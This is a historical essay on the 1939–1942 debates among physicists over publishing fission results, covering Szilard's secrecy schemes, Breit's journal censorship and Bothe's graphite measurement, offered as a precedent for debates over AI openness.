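# Nuclear Fission Secrecy Debates as a Precedent for AI Openness

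## What did physicists learn in 1939, and what else did a bomb need?

In nuclear fission, a neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) splits a heavy nucleus such as uranium's. The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in December 1938. For the next ten years, physicists and governments argued over who should know what about it. Some physicists tried to keep their results out of the journals, the United States built the first atomic bombs in secret, and after the war it proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

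The argument began over whether scientists should publish results that could be dangerous in a rival's hands. AI developers face the same question when they decide how much to disclose about how they build their systems, and people debating it now cite the physicists. Ord (2022) wrote *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a history of the bomb, with AI among the technologies in mind. He also warned of large differences, since the physicists worked on the brink of a total war and AI is not in itself a weapon. How far the precedent applies to AI depends a good deal on what the bomb's secrets were and how much work it required beyond knowing them.

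### Fission and the chain reaction

Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and took the products for new, heavier elements. Hahn and Strassmann found barium among the products, which made no sense at the time because barium has 56 protons and uranium has 92, and nobody had seen a nucleus throw off more than a particle or two. Meitner and Frisch (1939) explained the result in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* by picturing the nucleus as a drop of liquid. A neutron that enters the drop can set it moving so violently that it divides into two smaller drops, which repel each other and fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts of energy, compared with about 4 electronvolts from burning a carbon atom.

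Splitting one nucleus releases far too little energy to notice. A useful amount requires splitting more than a hundred billion billion nuclei, and the only practical way to do that is a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one fission cause further fissions. A chain reaction is possible only if fission releases neutrons as well as consuming them. In March 1939, physicists in Paris and at Columbia University in New York found that it does.

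Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who was already pressing his colleagues to keep such results secret, ran one of the Columbia experiments with Walter Zinn. Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, reported exposing 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide to slow neutrons and watching for fast ones coming out. Their detector gave about 50 pulses a minute, but only 5 when they shielded the uranium with cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons. From the difference they estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. The Paris group put the number between three and four. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, gives the true value as about 2.5, and the US Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* lists 2.42 for the kind of uranium that slow neutrons split.

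The number matters because most neutrons go to waste. Write ν for the neutrons released per fission and p for the chance that any one of them causes another fission. The multiplication factor k, which is the size of each generation of fissions relative to the one before, is then

k = ν × p

A chain reaction sustains itself only if k is at least 1. With ν at 2.5, p must be at least 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4, so four neutrons in every ten have to split another nucleus. Szilard and Zinn's estimate of two neutrons raises the requirement to 0.5, while the Paris estimate lowers it to about 0.3, making a chain reaction look easier than it was. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the project published in August 1945, illustrates how small the margin is. If 100 neutrons produce 105, k is 1.05 and the reaction doubles about every 14 generations, but if they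 produce 99, it dies out.

The Smyth Report's second chapter, *Statement Of The Problem*, describes three ways neutrons are lost and the remedies. One is escape through the surface of the uranium. A bigger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons this way, because its volume grows faster than its surface. The critical size is the size at which the neutrons produced equal the neutrons lost. Another is absorption by impurities, so both the uranium and everything around it must be extremely pure, in many cases with impurities down to a few parts per million. By 1940 the United States had produced no more than a few grams of uranium metal, of doubtful purity.

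The worst neutron losses occur in the uranium itself. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 readily. Uranium-238 tends to absorb neutrons of intermediate speed without splitting, and the fast neutrons released by fission must pass through that range as they slow down. A moderator, a material that slows neutrons, allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. A moderator should absorb almost no neutrons and should consist of light atoms, because a neutron loses more speed when it hits something near its own weight. The leading candidates were graphite, which is carbon, and heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms weigh twice the usual amount. Fermi and Szilard proposed setting lumps of uranium at intervals inside a block of graphite, so that neutrons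 would mostly slow down away from the uranium.

For years, nobody knew whether this would work. The first such structure at Columbia, in 1941, was a graphite cube about eight feet on an edge with about seven tons of uranium oxide spread through it. After tests on a larger one that autumn, Fermi reported a k of about 0.87, calculated for a structure so big that no neutrons leaked out. With 2.5 neutrons per fission, that corresponds to a p of 0.35, and 0.4 was needed. Everyone involved expected purer materials and a better layout to raise k, but nobody was certain it would reach 1. Fermi's team, by then in Chicago, achieved a self-sustaining reaction in December 1942, four years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery.

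### Two routes to a bomb

A reactor of this kind cannot explode like a bomb. Slow neutrons sustain the chain reaction so slowly that the heat drives the uranium apart before much of it has split. A bomb has to use fast neutrons, which requires enough fissile material (uranium-235 or plutonium) of high enough purity.

Separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 is the conceptually simpler route. The two are chemically identical and differ in mass by little more than one per cent, and in 1940 nobody had separated the isotopes of any element except hydrogen on a large scale. A calculation that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made in Britain in March 1940 made the effort look worthwhile, because it put the critical mass of uranium-235 as low as 0.6 kilograms. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls this a gross underestimate, but the estimate still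 opened the way to the weapon. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Americans ran several separation methods at once. The largest plant pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers, and another used magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms. The bomb itself was then fairly easy to make. It used a gun barrel to fire one piece of uranium-235 into another, and the United States used it without a full test. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, attributes that decision to a shortage of material, since Oak Ridge could not produce enough for a second bomb before January 1946.

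The plutonium route makes use of uranium-238's tendency to absorb neutrons. Inside a reactor, a uranium-238 nucleus that captures a neutron becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium and then into plutonium-239. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it, which is much easier than separating isotopes. The United States did this at Hanford in Washington State. The difficulty was in designing the bomb, because reactor-made plutonium contains an impurity, plutonium-240, that sets off the reaction too early for a gun design to work. The laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico had to develop implosion instead, using shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. One purpose of the Trinity test of 16 July 1945 was to find out whether implosion worked.

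Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs. The Americans pursued both because they did not know which would succeed, and they finished the first bomb of each type within three days of each other.

The American effort, which became known as the Manhattan Project, spent most of its money on these plants. The table combines dollar figures from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* with the shares Ord gives.

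| Part of the project | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium-235) | $1,188 million | 60% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 20% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |

The whole bomb programme had cost $1.83 billion by the end of August 1945, equal to nine days of American war spending. About 80 per cent went to the two sites that made fissile material, and 8 per cent went to science and design. The rest went to heavy water plants, overheads and the bombers.

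The labour was divided in a similar way. In June 1944 the project employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one American in a thousand. Ord puts the total at around 220,000 person-years, two-thirds of them in construction. Because workers kept leaving, some 500,000 people worked on the project in all. Ord does not divide the workforce by site, but the populations of the towns that housed it give a rough idea. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, by 1945 Oak Ridge had grown to about 75,000 people and Richland, next to Hanford, to 15,000. Los Alamos had 6,000.

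These figures understate the importance of the science in one respect. Ord distinguishes "insight", sudden progress by very talented people, from "grind", steady progress that money and ordinary labour can buy. Insight cost little money, but it could not be bought in quantity. Perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part, and no country could have trained many more of the best ones before the war ended. A programme could also spend years on the wrong problem because it lacked one idea. The American programme did not consider a fast-neutron uranium-235 bomb for two years, until British colleagues explained why slow neutrons would fail.

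### Feasibility, scientific principle and know-how

After 1945 politicians and newspapers often spoke of "the atomic secret", as if one fact separated countries with the bomb from countries without it. Scientists objected that the bomb rested on "facts of nature" open to scientists in any nation, as Wellerstein (2008), a historian of nuclear secrecy, recounts. Weart makes a related point by listing the discoveries involved. Physicists published some, including fission itself, the release of neutrons and the role of uranium-235. They withheld others, including the suitability of carbon as a moderator and the production of plutonium in reactors. No single item on the list was the secret of the bomb, and the list leaves out two other things a rival would have wanted to know.

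One secret was feasibility, the fact that a bomb could be built. Ord ranks it among the most important secrets of all, though it is only a single bit of information. Before 1945 nobody could tell a government whether a bomb would take years or decades, or how large an effort it would require. Ord compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets the prize. A cautious government might well stay out. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed everyone that a bomb could be built, and Dennis notes that no later bomb builder has had to wonder.

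The items on Weart's list are scientific principles, which anyone with a good laboratory can find and pass on in a few sentences. According to a book review from the Federation of American Scientists, the physicist Hans Bethe held that the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no secrets. That seems right in the long run, but discovery can take years. Some of the best laboratories in the world failed to recognise fission for four years, yet after its discovery at least three physicists saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Withholding a principle might therefore delay a rival by years or not at all, and the person withholding it has little way of knowing which.

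Know-how, which sociologists call tacit knowledge, is practical skill and detail that people learn by doing and can hardly convey on paper. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, but other laboratories still struggled to build one unless they hired somebody who had worked on one before. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests fizzled, partly because they were trying novel designs. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) describes a case in Iran, where engineers had the materials and plenty of information for making centrifuges, but the machines kept destroying themselves. The technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance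 a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more.

In an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Wellerstein said that information one can write down is rarely enough for technologies like these. He allowed for exceptions such as a computer virus, whose written code is the finished product.

### Training methods, model weights and compute

The comparison with AI uses three terms. Model weights are the numbers that make up an AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots, stored as a very large file. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. Anyone who copies the weights has the finished system. Training methods are the algorithms, data preparation and procedures a developer uses to produce the weights. They range from ideas that fit in a sentence to habits that engineers pick up on the job. Compute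 means the chips and processing time used to train and run models, which a developer has to buy or rent and supply with electricity.

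## Why did Szilard's attempt at voluntary secrecy fail in 1939?

Szilard had worried about chain reactions for five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. In 1933, shortly after fleeing Germany for England, he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could release enormous amounts of energy. He began filing British patents on the idea in the spring of 1934. He persuaded the government to keep the chain-reaction patent secret, warning of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs.

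Patenting was an odd way to hide an invention, since patents usually make inventions public. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace he thought Szilard wanted British officials to take an interest and pay for research, and that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans. According to *New report*, a summary of Grace's research on Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Szilard's motive is unclear, and the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

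In a 1935 letter quoted by Weart, Szilard proposed a first version of his pact to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with one another. Szilard predicted that most people would think it too early to act until it was too late. Leading British physicists gave him little encouragement. They thought his reaction would not work, suspected him of wanting money from the patents, and found the idea of secrecy in science alien. They were right about the reaction, because Szilard was thinking of elements such as beryllium and indium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent. Five weeks later, having heard about fission, he cabled to cancel the request.

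### From a private letter to an international scheme

By then Szilard was living in New York without a job. He thought Fermi, at Columbia, and Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, were the physicists most likely to see the possibility of a chain reaction, and he wanted to reach both before they said anything in public. A fever kept him in bed for a week or more, and meanwhile Fermi discussed the idea at a private meeting in Washington.

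Szilard eventually got a message to Fermi through their colleague Isidor Rabi. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard described going with Rabi to ask why. Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, meaning about 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means they may die of it. Szilard thought they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

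Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February. The two men were already in touch, and Joliot (1937) had offered Szilard the use of a high-voltage machine in Paris for an experiment. Szilard's letter was strangely tentative. He said he was writing only because he might have to send a cable in some weeks, and the letter would help Joliot understand it. Physicists in New York had discussed whether to keep work on neutron emission out of the journals, but had not reached a decision. Szilard later remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if the neutrons turned out to exist, which is much firmer than what he wrote. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on uranium, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but said nothing about secrecy.

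Szilard's cable never came, and Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski recalled that the group assumed the secrecy plan had been abandoned: "We simply published." Their note reporting that fission releases neutrons appeared in *Nature* on 18 March.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing that month. They sent two papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard met Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, in Washington. Szilard and Teller argued for secrecy. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority's wish. He agreed to have the journal hold the papers indefinitely.

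The agreement barely outlasted the meeting, because news of the French note reached the physicists before they left Washington. Fermi concluded that there was no longer anything to keep secret. Szilard answered that Joliot had published only a first step, since the note did not say how many neutrons each fission released. If Columbia kept withholding its results, he argued, Joliot would have to do the same, because otherwise Columbia would know his results without his knowing Columbia's. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who took some weeks to decide.

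Szilard and his friends used the delay to turn a private request into a plan. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré physicist, cabled the terms to Hans von Halban, an old friend who worked with Joliot and Kowarski. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, so that the submission date established who had been first, but the journals would delay printing until everyone was certain that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, the physicists would send their manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

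The prominent British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft quickly promised to back the plan, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington that had been working on neutrons from uranium. The organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. They also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. He also thought it would be very difficult to keep important results from military experts when the matter was already public. He went along anyway, and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing.

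Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because in February the American press had reported work by Richard Roberts of the Carnegie group. Szilard replied that Roberts's results were harmless and that the Carnegie group had promised to cooperate. In his final answer, Joliot said he had studied the question and favored publishing now. On 7 April his group sent *Nature* its estimate of the number of neutrons per fission.

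Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too. The French refusal alone would probably have led to that decision, but Szilard believed that a misunderstanding also contributed. Rabi had discovered on a visit to Illinois that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist there, knew Columbia's results, and he took this as proof that the secret was out. Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, under a pledge of secrecy.

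### Were the French reasons sound?

In a letter to Szilard of 19 April, Joliot said he had been among the first to understand the case for delaying publication. He accepted the principle of an agreement, provided it covered every laboratory likely to work on the question. He wrote that his only reason for refusing was that newspapers and journals had already explained what fission could mean for energy. This does not quite match his group's later recollections, which Weart drew on for a longer and less flattering list of reasons.

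The report about Roberts was a mistake. Roberts had seen delayed neutrons, which radioactive fragments give off some seconds after fission, and there are too few of them to sustain a chain reaction. When Szilard and Zinn looked for fast delayed neutrons, they counted two doubtful pulses in more than 12 minutes, compared with about 45 a minute from fission itself. The French had some excuse, because an American news release of 16 March had described their own discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's. But Joliot still refused after Szilard corrected the error by cable, so the error was probably not decisive.

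Joliot was largely right on the broader point that the subject was already public. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reports that an American magazine linked fission with explosives as early as 11 February. But the press did not yet have the number of neutrons per fission, which Szilard was trying to keep secret.

The French also feared that rivals would publish first, and that without the credit they would struggle to raise money for nuclear power. The race was close. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lew Kowarski's Interview*, Kowarski places one Paris experiment eight days before Fermi's and another eight days after. But Columbia was the only other group then doing a similar experiment, and it was offering to wait. The scheme also protected priority by date of submission.

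It did much less for funding, since an unpublished paper held by an editor would hardly impress an industrial backer. Joliot had connections with Union Minière, the Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo, and reached early agreements with it about future industrial work. *The discovery of the neutron and its consequences (1930–1940)* (Nesvizhevsky and Villain, 2017) reports that in the first days of May his group filed patents on nuclear power and on a nuclear explosion. The worry about money therefore seems well founded, at least from the group's point of view.

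The French also doubted the scheme because of who seemed to be behind it. As far as they knew, it came from two refugees on the margins of physics at Columbia, and they found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact without precedent. Their doubt was reasonable, although the organisers had more support than the French realised. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the plan more plausible. This looks like the easiest of the problems to fix, but Fermi and Bohr would have had to recommend a policy in which neither had much faith.

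Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. But he was willing to set that principle aside for a complete agreement, so it does not fully explain why he refused Szilard's request.

He and his colleagues also thought, like Fermi and Bohr, that a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all. They were right about the bomb they had in mind, which was made of tons of natural uranium. Even Szilard told Weisskopf at the end of March that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane and would have to go by boat. The French had not seriously considered separating uranium-235, and nobody had discovered plutonium. Bohr considered separation that April and said making a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country.

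Their strongest objection, which Bohr and Fermi shared, was that manuscripts passing among laboratories in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union eventually. Nobody tested this in 1939, but a leak is likely to be slower than publication, and readers of *Nature* acted on the French paper within days.

### What the number set off

Columbia's papers appeared on 15 April and the French one a week later. Szilard and Zinn called their estimate of about two neutrons per fission rough. The Paris group estimated 3.5 ± 0.7, a range that does not include the precise value of 2.41 given by Nesvizhevsky and Villain.

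A difference of one or two neutrons per fission can decide whether a chain reaction looks possible, because k is the number of neutrons per fission multiplied by p, the chance that each one causes another fission. Nobody knew in 1939 how high p could go. The table shows what each estimate implies if p is 0.4, at which a chain reaction is just possible, and if p is about 0.35, which Fermi's graphite structure achieved in 1941.

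| Neutrons per fission | k if p is 0.4 | k if p is about 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia's estimate: about 2 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| True value: about 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Paris estimate: 3 to 4 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.04 to 1.39 |

Fermi's structure would have looked hopeless by Columbia's figure but would already have been a working reactor by the French one. Weart reports that the French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A few weeks later, Adler and von Halban (1939), in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus*, warned readers of *Nature* that a system rich in uranium might explode.

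The response in Germany took two days. On 24 April the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. Separately, the Göttingen physicist Georg Joos alerted the education ministry after a colleague gave a talk on uranium as a source of energy. The ministry called a conference for 29 April, where participants decided to secure all the uranium in Germany, and the official in charge banned exports of uranium compounds. By the summer the army had an office for nuclear research. Badash and colleagues note that no other power had a military office devoted to fission when war broke out in September.

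The British moved almost as fast. George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College London, warned the government, and on 26 April the minister for coordinating defence asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could. Belgium had little in stock, but the head of Union Minière agreed to report any unusual interest in it. Thomson began experiments, as did Mark Oliphant at Birmingham. The effort then faded because the government's chief scientific adviser did not believe in the bomb. It revived only after Frisch and Peierls made their calculation in 1940.

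The Soviet case is less certain. The physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery meant a bomb could destroy a city within a radius of perhaps ten kilometres. Weart says only that the French work may have prompted Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, and others to write to the Academy of Sciences about uranium.

MIRI concludes that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. The timing supports this for Germany and, more loosely, for Britain. But silence in Paris might not have prevented those programmes. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley was already looking for neutrons from fission in February, and others would presumably have measured them before long. It seems Szilard could have expected a delay at most, and it is hard to say how long it would have been.

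### A secret that any one laboratory could end

A result stays secret only if everybody who has it stays quiet. Suppose that ten laboratories have the same result, and that each holds it back with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten hold it back is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so somebody publishes about 65 per cent of the time, even though every laboratory is individually quite reliable. For the secret to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving, each laboratory would have to hold back with a probability of about 0.99.

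The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. They consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, but who each judge with some error whether an action would do good. If any member can take the action alone, whoever judges it most favourably in effect decides for the group. The group will then act too often, and the problem gets worse as the group grows. One remedy they discuss is for members to defer to the group's view, which is close to what Fermi did in Washington when he accepted the wish of the majority. Joliot was not at that meeting, and nobody had asked him to accept a majority decision.

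The curse describes part of what happened, since a single refusal undid an agreement that most of those involved had accepted. But the model fits the case badly in several respects. First, only two laboratories, Paris and Columbia, had a usable estimate of the neutrons per fission in April 1939. If each of two laboratories holds back with a probability of 0.9, the secret survives 81 per cent of the time, so the number of laboratories does not explain the failure. That number would have mattered more as others caught up, including German laboratories that had no part in the pact. In June the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published a review in a German journal saying that uranium could explode violently.

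Each laboratory's decision depended on what the others did. Fermi wanted to publish because Joliot had, Joliot refused to withhold his results partly because he thought the Americans had let the news out, and Pegram gave up on secrecy after Joliot refused. Eugene Wigner, a colleague of Szilard's, told British physicists that the Americans were willing to cooperate but feared losing out if others published and they did not. When each side will keep quiet only if it expects the others to, trust matters more than the number of participants. If Joliot meant what he wrote on 19 April, a credible assurance that the others would keep quiet might have persuaded him. If he cared mainly about credit and money, he would have gained by publishing even if everyone else kept silent, and Szilard would have needed to offer him some compensation. The evidence does not settle which explanation is closer to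 the truth.

The curse also applies only if the action is harmful on balance, which is not obvious here. The paper that alerted Germany also alerted Britain, and in the interview with Grace, Wellerstein credits British scientists with the real impetus for the Manhattan Project. Someone who wanted the Allies to get the bomb first might reasonably be unsure whether Joliot had harmed the Allies, though someone who wanted nobody to have it would have less reason for doubt.

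Physicists could still withhold later results after the first publication, contrary to the simple model, because there was more to find out. Szilard's argument that holdouts would come round depended on there being more to discover. The argument could not have kept the neutron number secret, since the French were about to publish it, and it gave him little leverage over a group that was keeping pace with Columbia. In July he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still establish "a sort of second line of defense", as physicists in the United States did in 1940.

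## How did physicists come to censor themselves in 1940, and did it slow Germany?

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission and on anything else of military interest. Physicists in the neutral United States and Soviet Union kept publishing much as before. Szilard therefore had to make his second attempt at secrecy mainly in America.

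Szilard tried the government first. He and Albert Einstein had appealed to President Roosevelt in 1939, which led to an advisory committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs. Szilard hoped the committee would take charge of secrecy. In a letter that Weart quotes, he told Briggs that a physicist without a reputation makes a real sacrifice by not publishing, and that nobody should ask for it without offering something in return. He suggested supplementing the physicist's university salary, perhaps from a special fund. The committee did very little about this or anything else. The only response Szilard got came at one of its rare meetings, on 27 April 1940, when an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the uranium scientists might get together and impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

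### What the physicists withheld

Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper calculating how a uranium-graphite reactor would behave. He concluded that there was a strong chance of making one work, and he asked the editor to delay printing the paper until further notice. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who had worked with Fermi on fission from the beginning, to hold back a doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, which was already in proof. Szilard had wanted to compensate young physicists like Anderson.

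Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which would decide whether graphite could serve as a moderator. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the target area a nucleus presents to a passing neutron, in units called barns. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, date the measurement to April 1940 and give the result as 3.0 millibarns (thousandths of a barn), which was very encouraging. When Szilard proposed keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But Pegram, who in 1939 had decided in favor of publication, now asked Fermi to keep quiet, and he did.

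In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". Turner argued that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element, later named plutonium, which should also be fissionable. This was the easier route to a bomb, though Turner apparently did not realise it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, which was hardly true. Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

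This system depended on one man noticing the right papers in time, and in June he missed one. The *Physical Review* of 15 June carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. They were studying new elements and had not realised that their work was relevant to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

By then the German army was pursuing the remains of the French army, and many American physicists had changed their minds about secrecy. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier, but that the country was now in many respects "essentially on a war basis".

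### How Breit's committee worked

Lawrence was writing to Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin whom Szilard and Wigner had won over in long conversations. Breit had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and sat in a division of its research council. Around the beginning of June he argued there for censorship. Some members were sceptical, but the council appointed a committee on publications and made Breit chairman of its subcommittee on uranium. Without waiting for further instructions, he began writing to journal editors.

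Under Breit's plan, an editor who received a paper related to fission would send it to the subcommittee before printing it. Members passed the paper around by post and commented on it. If they judged it harmless, the journal could print it. Otherwise, the paper went only to a limited number of people working on the subject. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, perhaps as a book, with the original date on each and an acknowledgement of the author's public spirit, so authors would still get credit, though late. The plan did not include Szilard's idea of paying them.

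The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the subcommittee controlled everything American physicists published on fission. No government body took part, and no law required anyone to cooperate.

Much of the plan resembled Szilard's scheme of 1939, but it was easier to carry out. Physicists in Britain were already keeping quiet because of the war, and Joliot's collaborators had fled to England, so an American who withheld a result no longer risked seeing the French publish it in *Nature* the next month. The request also came from a committee of the National Academy, whereas the French in 1939 thought it came from two refugees. And the plan relied on a few editors rather than on the judgement of every laboratory. McMillan and Abelson were willing to cooperate but did not know their letter contained anything to hide, and under this plan an editor would have caught it.

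The physicists thought the secrecy would be temporary, and even the military planners expected to lift most of it soon after the war. In the interview with Grace, Wellerstein said it gradually changed from self-censorship by individuals to censorship by the journals, then to secrecy under civilian government agencies, and finally to military secrecy once the army took over the project. He considered the self-censorship campaign Szilard's most important contribution, partly because it led to institutions of secrecy that lasted much longer than anyone intended.

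### Bothe's graphite

Weart writes that if Fermi had published the withheld carbon measurement, the course of the Second World War might conceivably have changed. German physicists measured the same quantity, found that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. The Nuclear Museum's profile of Walther Bothe, the physicist responsible for the German measurement, gives a similar account. Heisenberg, the German project's leading theorist, also blamed Bothe after the war. Park and colleagues reexamined the wartime reports and reached a different conclusion.

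Bothe and Peter Jensen did the experiment in Heidelberg in January 1941. They built a sphere 110 centimetres across out of electrographite from the Siemens company, which they thought was probably the purest carbon anyone made in large quantities. They put a neutron source in the middle, lowered the sphere into a tank of water, and left small detectors inside it overnight at different distances from the centre. Then they repeated the measurement with a layer of cadmium around the sphere to block slow neutrons coming back from the water. The difference between the two runs showed how quickly those neutrons died away inside the graphite. From this they calculated the diffusion length L, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread before something absorbs them. The absorption cross section σₐ follows from

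σₐ = 1 ÷ (3 × N² × σₛ × L²)

where N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume and σₛ is the scattering cross section, the target area for neutrons that merely bounce off.

Heisenberg had estimated that carbon's absorption cross-section for neutrons was 3 millibarns, which implied a diffusion length of 61 centimetres in graphite. Bothe and Jensen found a diffusion length of 36 centimetres. Absorption is inversely proportional to the square of the diffusion length, so the graphite was absorbing about three times as much as Heisenberg had assumed, and they put the cross-section at 9.2 millibarns.

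To check whether impurities explained the discrepancy, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the 3.3 grams of ash. If impurities accounted for all of it, the ash should have absorbed about 25 per cent of the neutrons in the test, but it absorbed about 7 per cent. They therefore attributed most of the absorption to the carbon itself, and put its absorption cross-section at 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1. Karl-Heinz Höcker, another physicist in the project, had calculated that a reactor using carbon would stop multiplying neutrons at 7.8 millibarns. Bothe and Jensen concluded that carbon could hardly be used without enriched uranium.

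Bothe and Jensen had missed the boron in their graphite. A boron atom absorbs slow neutrons roughly 200,000 times as strongly as a carbon atom does, but much of the boron escaped as vapour when the graphite burned and so was not left in the ash. They had considered this kind of loss and dismissed it because the graphite had already been through a much hotter furnace, which should have driven off anything volatile. This was reasonable, and chemists did not fully understand why it was wrong until the 1950s.

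Wilhelm Hanle, who had been studying impurities in carbon at Göttingen, found the boron three months later by vaporising samples in an electric arc and examining the light. By March 1942 he had narrowed the amount to between six and eight boron atoms per million carbon atoms. Seven per million is enough to explain the result. Using the effective cross sections that Park and colleagues give, 619 barns for boron and 3.15 millibarns for carbon, the calculation is

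3.15 + (0.000007 × 619,000) ≈ 7.5 millibarns

and a trace of cadmium brings the total to about 7.7. Park and colleagues arrived at 7.7 by another route as well. They corrected Bothe's own data for the scattering cross section, which he, Heisenberg and Fermi had all taken to be about a fifth too low. So Bothe was not far wrong about the graphite he had. He was wrong about pure carbon.

### Was the mistake what stopped them?

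Bothe's mistake was apparently not the reason Germany gave up graphite, since Hanle's discovery did not revive it. In a report of 28 February 1942 reviewing the whole uranium project, the German army acknowledged that the graphite contained a little boron and that carbon's true absorption was therefore probably lower than Bothe's figure. It still rejected graphite because it was "practically impossible to produce carbon with a higher degree of purity".

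That judgement was defensible in Germany. Manufacturers make graphite from coke, and the purest comes from petroleum. Siemens had used American petroleum coke until the imports stopped in January 1940, and then increasingly had to use coke from coal. All coke was scarce because the steel industry needed it. In early 1940, Hanle and Georg Joos tried and failed to drive the boron out of carbon with a current of 300 amps. They found that charred sugar contained almost no boron, and Joos proposed having a factory make a few kilograms for testing, whereas Fermi's reactor would need hundreds of tons of graphite.

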